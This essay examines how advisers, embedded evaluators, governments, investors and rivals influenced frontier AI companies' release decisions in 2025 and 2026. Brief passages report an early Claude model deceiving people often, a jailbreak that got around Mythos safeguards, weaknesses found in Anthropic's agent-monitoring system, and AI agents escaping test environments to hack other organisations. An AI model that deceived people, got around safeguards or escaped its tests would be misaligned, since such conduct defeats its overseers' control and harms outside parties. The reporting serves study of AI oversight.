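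Anthropic formed a council of former senators and national security officials in August 2025 to advise on government uses of AI. Members like these can explain how defence officials think, and they also know the people who buy for defence ministries. An investigator would want to know whether the company used them for their advice or their contacts.

### What evaluators found before they moved in

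Evaluators usually see more than a council does, but until 2026 they mostly got access late. Some had no access before a release, some had less than a week, and a few had more than 20 working days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. By then a model may already have caused harm inside the company. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors a model, which testing the model alone won't reveal. The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, has recommended testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including after the developer adds new tools.

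In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally, because it deceived people so often. Anthropic trained the model further, released a later version and published Apollo's advice. Apollo's finding may have changed what was released, but Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar problems in early versions and might well have fixed the model without Apollo.

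METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report came too late to affect the model it concerned, Claude Opus 4.6, and affected only Anthropic's written justification for a decision it had already made. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small survey about use of the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of tests it had run itself since the release. It published its review on 8 May, three months after Opus 4.6 came out, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

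METR's access was good by the standards of the time. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR could also draw on material from an earlier review: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

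Government testers have had a similar experience. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the testers could get the model to give answers its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic still released it, which was not unusual because other models had the same weakness. In 2025 OpenAI said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of flaws in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes in response.

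Evaluators have a fair record of getting companies to fix safeguards and correct documents, but cases where they stopped a release that a company wanted are much harder to find.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they were first given two days, then invited back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even so, influential people read their findings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites the METR investigation when he describes the break-in, one of his two reasons for slowing down. He would have heard of the break-in without METR, but probably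 not in such detail.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In that September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Altman replied that this was a good idea and OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

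The companies then had to agree terms. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access.

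Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share these details if they really matter. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

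Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories it defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

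The agreements OpenAI announced with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November cover much less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

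| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they see | Most of what internal risk teams see | Agreed models, data and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and many records of past runs |
| Publishing | Free, apart from predefined categories | Free, apart from confidential material; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Results on released models only, after OpenAI has requested removals |
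| Who must obey them | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, receives Transluce's complete findings, so a worrying result would reach the committee even if OpenAI kept it from the public. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about its access. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and approves each member of the team.

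Goodfire is the least independent of the four. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

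Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to find out how a decision was made, because people object in messages long before they object in a report. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

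By early December, one of the four had complained publicly. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It is too early to tell who is right about the agreement. But Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, and without it outsiders might have heard nothing until the final report.

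### The objection that they cannot stop anything

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom financial regulators place inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that he has left out what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop its supervisor's pay, and it knows from the start that the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order. An evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish can't escalate in this way, and an AI company can presumably end an arrangement that it entered voluntarily.

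They are right about authority but may be a little too pessimistic about influence, since a company preparing to sell shares or defending itself in court has good reason to fear a critical report. But the report has to come out in time to affect the company's decisions. METR could warn Anthropic's leaders about a training run on the day it started, but the public might not read about it until months later.

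"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic's own staff read a total of 50 records of agent activity a week. If each of the six METR researchers read that many, together they would cover only 0.3% of the records the company's monitors flag. They will have to choose what to look at, and Anthropic's monitors will have selected much of what they choose from.

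Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists among five principles for legislation. A law could settle the fourth test by preventing a company from removing its evaluators. Whether the evaluators could stop a model would still depend on the powers the law gave them.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did about as well at language and mathematics.

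When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public exercise, about respect for people with disabilities. It did not switch Claude to the public's constitution. One added principle is a small effect for an exercise that drew 38,252 votes, but it is more than most consultations can be shown to have.

In August 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world. It asked them to judge possible answers to contentious questions and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. These mostly matched. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and put off or declined others. For instance, participants were more willing than the company to accept political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined to let its models produce it.

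Both companies published enough for outsiders to see what they had done with the answers. But the exercises covered the wording of behaviour documents, which is among the easiest things to change in AI development. The companies did not ask participants whether to train a larger model or how long to test it.

Newer exercises are larger or more open, but they don't give participants more authority. Anthropic used Claude to interview about 81,000 of its users about their hopes and fears for AI, and published the results in March 2026. In September 2026, Microsoft AI invited comments on its draft code of conduct. The most useful thing Microsoft AI could publish next is a list of the comments it accepted and rejected, with reasons.

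### A standards body run by the companies

If several companies adopted the same standard for what counts as an adequate safety test, the people who wrote it could influence all of them at once. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

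The AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch by early 2027 would set practical benchmarks for the safety promises the three companies have already made and help developers test models before release. The companies had not decided whether it should also test models itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive. They had also sounded out Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, about leading it.

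The planned Standards Authority is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the laboratories had first wanted federal oversight. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry because the law requires nearly all of them to join, and a government agency supervises it. This legal backing matters because an AI company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked a ruling.

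Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose this kind of regulation, arguing that it would mainly protect current leaders from competition. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reported in October that the three founders had not yet agreed on key questions. Until they do, it makes sense to treat the authority as a proposal. Its first rules on who can join, who pays and who can remove its chief executive will be a better guide to its independence than the list of famous candidates.

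### Borrowed credibility and quiet advice

Critics think advisers mainly make a company look responsible. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't independent when OpenAI has the final say over so much of what the assessors examine. A company can also choose advisers it expects to be polite. Advisers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism, even if nobody asks them to.

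Defenders reply that the best advice comes early and leaves no public record, when a company shows an unfinished plan to someone it trusts and can still drop it easily. OpenAI says it consulted several members of its well-being council while designing parental controls for ChatGPT, before the council formally existed. Apollo Research similarly argues for confidential access, saying that an outsider can examine secret material and report only the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also thinks outsiders can bring fresh perspectives, but insists that they should complement internal processes rather than replace them.

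All this is plausible but hard to verify, because an adviser who stopped three bad ideas and one whom everyone ignored would both say they had valuable conversations. Confidentiality protects the effective adviser, but it also makes the ignored one look more influential than they were.

A few kinds of record can show whether outside advisers and evaluators changed a company's decisions, without revealing secrets. METR published its original review of Anthropic's Risk Report and an updated one, so readers can see what it objected to before the company made changes. Transluce has promised to list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A council could list its recommendations, with the date of each and whether the company had already announced its decision. An adviser who can't name a plan that changed may still have had influence, but others have little reason to rely on it.

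## Finding the outsiders who can block, pay for or redirect a decision

An AI company can ignore its advisers, but it can't train a large model without chips or lawfully sell one where a government has forbidden it. A reader can find the outsiders with this kind of power over a decision by listing what the decision needs from outside the company (consent, money, computing power or legal permission) and who supplies each item. The next step is to find out whether each party has ever refused and, if so, what the company did next.

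The record of refusals matters because a supplier who has never refused may know the company could go elsewhere. The insurer in the school example can stop a trip only if no other insurer will cover it. The list for a model release would include the cloud companies that run the model, the investors who pay for it and the governments of its users' countries. Before June 2026, the US government could have gone near the bottom of the list, since it had never explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

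### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, to find and repair weaknesses in their own software under Project Glasswing. Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

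Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic about it. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June while talking to them about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's most powerful models. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

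The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a national security threat, with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also phoned Dario Amodei on President Trump's instructions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

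Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version without a licence, wherever they lived. The government treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off by about 10 p.m. Amodei realised that the letter meant taking the models offline and rang Lutnick that night, who replied that this was the goal.

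So an order about foreigners effectively blocked the whole release. Someone who read only the export rules would have missed this, because it depended on a practical fact about Anthropic's customer records.

### Why the government acted

Officials told Anthropic that the jailbreak gave users dangerous hacking capabilities. One told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, so the others did not pose the same threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously and could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the model or pausing access.

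The administration also had older grievances. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

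Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Later tests supported Anthropic's case because less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

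Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, thought the response was far out of proportion to the findings. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading rival models had the same weakness. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed those powers for an online service. If these critics are right, the jailbreak was a poor reason for the shutdown, and the older grievances probably mattered more than the letter suggests.

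The public record can't settle that. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that almost all of it is second-hand and that much comes from people with an interest in how others understand the affair. For example, only one source supports the claim that the government acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

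### Amazon's part

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and one of its main suppliers of computing power. It is also a rival, because it trains its own models. Its shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes, yet Anthropic withdrew its best models within about a day of Jassy's conversation with Bessent. Anthropic's charter would not have revealed that Amazon could bring this about.

But there is little evidence that Amazon wanted that result. Jassy raised the matter on a call arranged for another purpose, and told Bessent that he worried about all companies' frontier models. Amazon also had $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if Anthropic suffered. Still, Jassy must have known that the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, and he mentioned the jailbreak anyway.

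At least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which does not name them. An investigator should try to find out who they were and what they asked for. If several of Anthropic's direct competitors called to demand a shutdown, the episode would look less like a security scare and more like an attack on a rival.

### What Anthropic agreed to

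Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend to show that it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found its changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

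On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw and The Indian Express (2026) quotes. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Anthropic has also promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, lend them technical staff, and provide computing power for government research.

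A government that can keep a product off the market can ask for a lot in return for letting it back. This one obtained a different safeguard and a role in later releases. It is hard to tell how large that role is, because the published terms do not include a right for officials to refuse the next model or grounds for refusing it. Anthropic also describes some of the promises as an extension of work it had done with the government for nearly two years.

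### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the shutdown, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch.

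OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI suggested names and officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI's own rules do not seem to have required the limit, since the company had found that the model was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Altman told staff that the company was limiting the release because the government had asked, and that this was the best way to get to a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information.

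CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

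The official was formally right. Nobody has pointed to a law or order that made OpenAI wait, and OpenAI itself called the arrangement voluntary. But the government influenced the release, whether or not it had the authority to delay it. OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's best model off the market in a day. Without the government's request, OpenAI would almost certainly have launched more widely in June, since it said publicly that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

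The request delayed OpenAI by about 13 days. It also let officials comment on who would be among the first customers, which Altman disliked. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argued that the United States now had an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules". If Congress required licences, a company could at least read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. OpenAI could do neither, though it got its answer quickly.

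### The presidential order of June 2026

The administration had planned a more orderly process. On 20 May it invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the following afternoon. The draft would have let companies choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the draft as about as mild an intervention as the government could have written.

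David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still advised him informally, had called the president that morning. White House officials had thought Sacks supported the order. He argued that a voluntary review could turn into a compulsory one, slow American companies and help China.

Accounts of the other calls conflict. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), Musk said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. OpenAI supported the order, but Semafor reports that the campaign against it succeeded because its members could appeal to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's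 office who wanted AI to advance faster.

Sacks's call may have given Trump a reason to do what he already preferred, as the teacher's remark about the muddy farm may have done for the head. One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". But Trump had let his staff invite the executives and fly some of them halfway to Washington, which suggests that he would have signed if nobody had called.

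Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order without a ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds two notable changes in the section on frontier models. The review now lasts up to 30 days instead of 90, and officials running the process must consult the Commerce Secretary. Technology companies had asked for 14 days, so they got most of the reduction they wanted. They had made that request before the ceremony, so the phone calls may have only delayed the order. The public record does not show whether the calls also shortened the review.

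The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director of the NSA the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests. It also says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing. The May draft contained the same sentence, so the callers did not obtain it. That sentence limits the government less than it seems to, because another section preserves government departments' existing legal powers. Lutnick used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

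On the day of the signing, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

### Who was in the briefing room

The order gave officials 60 days to design the review. They finished by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House the next day. The administration decided not to publish the finished design.

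Most of what outsiders know comes from Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The review applies to closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A source familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition and only a handful of companies had attended. Smaller developers fear customers will prefer models with what looks like government approval, which they may be unable to get for models that anyone can download. The exemption for downloadable models could equally help these developers, because they can release one without waiting a month.

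This briefing was the closest thing in American AI policy to "the room", but the document was already finished when attendees heard about it that Tuesday. The companies that shaped it would have done so in the two months before, so being absent from those conversations mattered more than being absent from the briefing. Anthropic, for example, says it worked closely with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national security agencies while the government developed the approach behind the June order.

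During the review, a company would reportedly hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. If companies follow that rule, it will delay some internal deployment, which other reviews mostly don't affect.

Within three months, technology leaders helped to postpone an order, the government took down one company's models after another company's warning, and several of the same companies discussed how the government would review their next models. On the evidence of this summer, officials have the final word when they choose to use it, but a few executives have a lot of influence over when they do, so the government does not act separately from the industry.

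### What other governments and courts can do

Other public bodies have powers over AI companies that are easier to look up. What they can do today differs a good deal from what they might do later.

The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, but the European Commission gained its main powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month, after their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right,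 the EU could keep a model from European customers but could not stop the internal work that caused the harm.

American states mostly require AI companies to disclose information. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. That is a small sum for the companies the law covers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has gone further and is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July.

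None of these state laws requires a company to get permission before a release, but they can change how it decides. For example, OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the rules in California and Europe. The companies also try to influence the states. Semafor reports that OpenAI has been promoting state regulation with the White House's agreement, even though an earlier order threatened states that pass AI laws the administration dislikes. In Congress, a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

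Courts could do more than any of these laws. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Four days later California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, arguing that the company should have foreseen it. A judge who granted the nonprofits' request could stop frontier development across the United States. So far the nonprofits have only made the request, and a large claim can fail on a question of timing, as Musk's did against OpenAI in May. Lawsuits have already forced companies to hand over documents that show who decided what.

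The Pentagon used its power as a customer to press Anthropic for a contract that allowed any lawful use of Claude, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March it labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the models in work for the Pentagon. No American business had received that label before. Anthropic challenged it in court and, as far as the public record shows, kept both restrictions despite the pressure.

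| Source of power | What it can do to a frontier AI company now | What it had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Bar foreigners from a model, which can mean shutting it down | Kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days |
| The June 2026 order | Review a model for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | Produced an unpublished framework |
| EU AI Act | Test a model, keep it off the European market, fine its provider | Led to questions, with investigations reportedly planned |
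| California's SB 53 | Require published safety rules and incident reports | Prompted companies to publish more |
| New York and Illinois laws | Nothing until January 2027 | Led New York to open registration for developers |
| Courts | Order a company to stop, pay or disclose | Forced disclosure; newer cases are undecided |
| The Pentagon | Refuse to buy, and keep contractors from using a model in its work | Excluded Anthropic, which went to court |

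### Investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers

AI companies need outside money, but no single investor has much power over them by withholding it while many others want to invest. Shortly before the shutdown, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to add up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Losing Amazon's money would hurt, but it probably would not stop a training run at a company whose latest round raised five times what Amazon has invested so far. Musk found in 2018 that a funder who leaves can be replaced, and Microsoft's strongest move in 2023 was to offer OpenAI's staff jobs rather than threaten its investment. An investor's refusal would matter much more in a downturn, when a company might not find other funding.

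Computing power is harder to replace because few companies can supply it at this scale, so AI companies try not to depend on one supplier. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider. It later had the right to match rivals' offers, which it gave up in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. Within a week, OpenAI had also signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic buys from Amazon and Google, has deals with Nvidia and AMD, and committed in November 2025 to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Nolan reports that Anthropic is now hiring engineers to design its own chips. OpenAI unveiled a chip in June that it had made with Broadcom. A supplier that might have had a veto over these companies in 2023 could now mainly delay them.

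These contracts may influence decisions more through the bills than through any threat to cut off supply. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That total mixes firm contracts with plans OpenAI could still change, so the Amazon contract is a better basis for a calculation. It is worth $38 billion over seven years, which would be about $5.4 billion a year, or a little over $100 million a week, if OpenAI paid evenly. At that rate, OpenAI would have paid Amazon nearly $200 million during the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6. OpenAI could still use the computers for older models and research, so that money was not all wasted. But the bills continue whether or not a new model is on sale, and a finance chief will point this out at any meeting about postponing a release.

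Part of the commercial pressure on an AI company comes from contracts its own leaders signed, though they sometimes describe it as coming entirely from rivals. Someone investigating a rushed release should therefore also find out who approved the company's largest computing contracts, perhaps two years earlier, and whether anyone asked at the time what would happen if a model needed another three months of safety work.

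Chinese developers are in a weaker position because the US government restricts which chips they can obtain. They got round this partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to those data centres completely.

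Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful, and the forecast hasn't come true yet. But the forecast fits the idea that a government can slow a foreign company's releases. Chip controls affect when Chinese companies can train large models, though the companies' own leaders and researchers still choose what to train. Years of these controls have not stopped Chinese developers from competing. In August Nolan described the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

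### Whether competition decides

Many executives think rivals are the outsiders with the most influence. The leaders of the largest laboratories said in September that none of them could slow down alone. But companies held back models several times in 2026, and each case is a slightly different test of that claim.

In April Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to the public, because the model could find serious flaws in widely used software. It gave access to twelve organisations first and then to about 40 more. No government had ordered the restriction, and Anthropic later raised money at a valuation close to a trillion dollars. This is only moderate evidence that a company can withhold a model without losing its position in the industry, because Anthropic still supplied important customers and put Fable 5 on general sale two months later.

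The June shutdown tested the same thing, though Anthropic didn't choose it. The company went 19 days without its best model on the market, which Herrera and Nolan called an existential threat to it. By November it was selling shares to the public. A frontier AI company can evidently survive a few weeks without its best model, at least when its older models stay on sale and its main rival is also waiting for the government.

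The GPT-5.6 delay is weaker evidence about competition, since OpenAI waited because officials asked it to. It suggests a company will accept a delay more readily when its rivals face the same demands. OpenAI's decision in September to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of free choice. OpenAI said it scrapped the model because of its faults, and it accepted the setback while competitors were free to release their own models.

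Almost all these cases concern finished models. A company that keeps a model from the public can keep using it for its own research and training the next one, so it gives up sales without necessarily falling behind. Of the examples from 2026, only Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run in November was a voluntary delay to the start of a main training run. When leaders say they can't slow down alone, they may mean delaying training, and the public has much less evidence about how much of that delay their companies could withstand.

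The dispute over the May order also shows how competition can shape what company heads want without making them all act alike. OpenAI, which had one of the strongest models, supported a government review. The people who reportedly opposed it included the heads of Meta and xAI, which were trying to catch up. A review that delays every company by 90 days might be easier to accept for a company that is ahead than for one hoping to overtake it. If competition left nobody free to decide, companies' competitive positions would predict their views on the review better than their heads' beliefs would. That fits what happened in May, but Musk denies having lobbied, and one episode is not enough to establish a pattern.

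The delays so far have been short. Anthropic's restraint in April kept a model of that strength from the public for about two months, and OpenAI's in June lasted about two weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote about a company that stops for long enough to lose years of work while its rivals continue, and no frontier AI company has tried that.

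## Estimating how much difference one party made

When US officials took Fable 5 off the market in June, nobody doubted that they had made the difference. Most influence is harder to see. For example, an adviser might recommend a delay and the company might then delay, but its leaders may have already planned to.

Robert Dahl worked on this problem in *The Concept of Power* (1957), before his study of New Haven. He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman has power over drivers if he makes them turn off when they would otherwise have gone straight on. In general, Dahl says, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He uses "influence" to mean the same thing.

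### Dahl's measure

Dahl turned the idea into a subtraction:

M = p₁ − p₂

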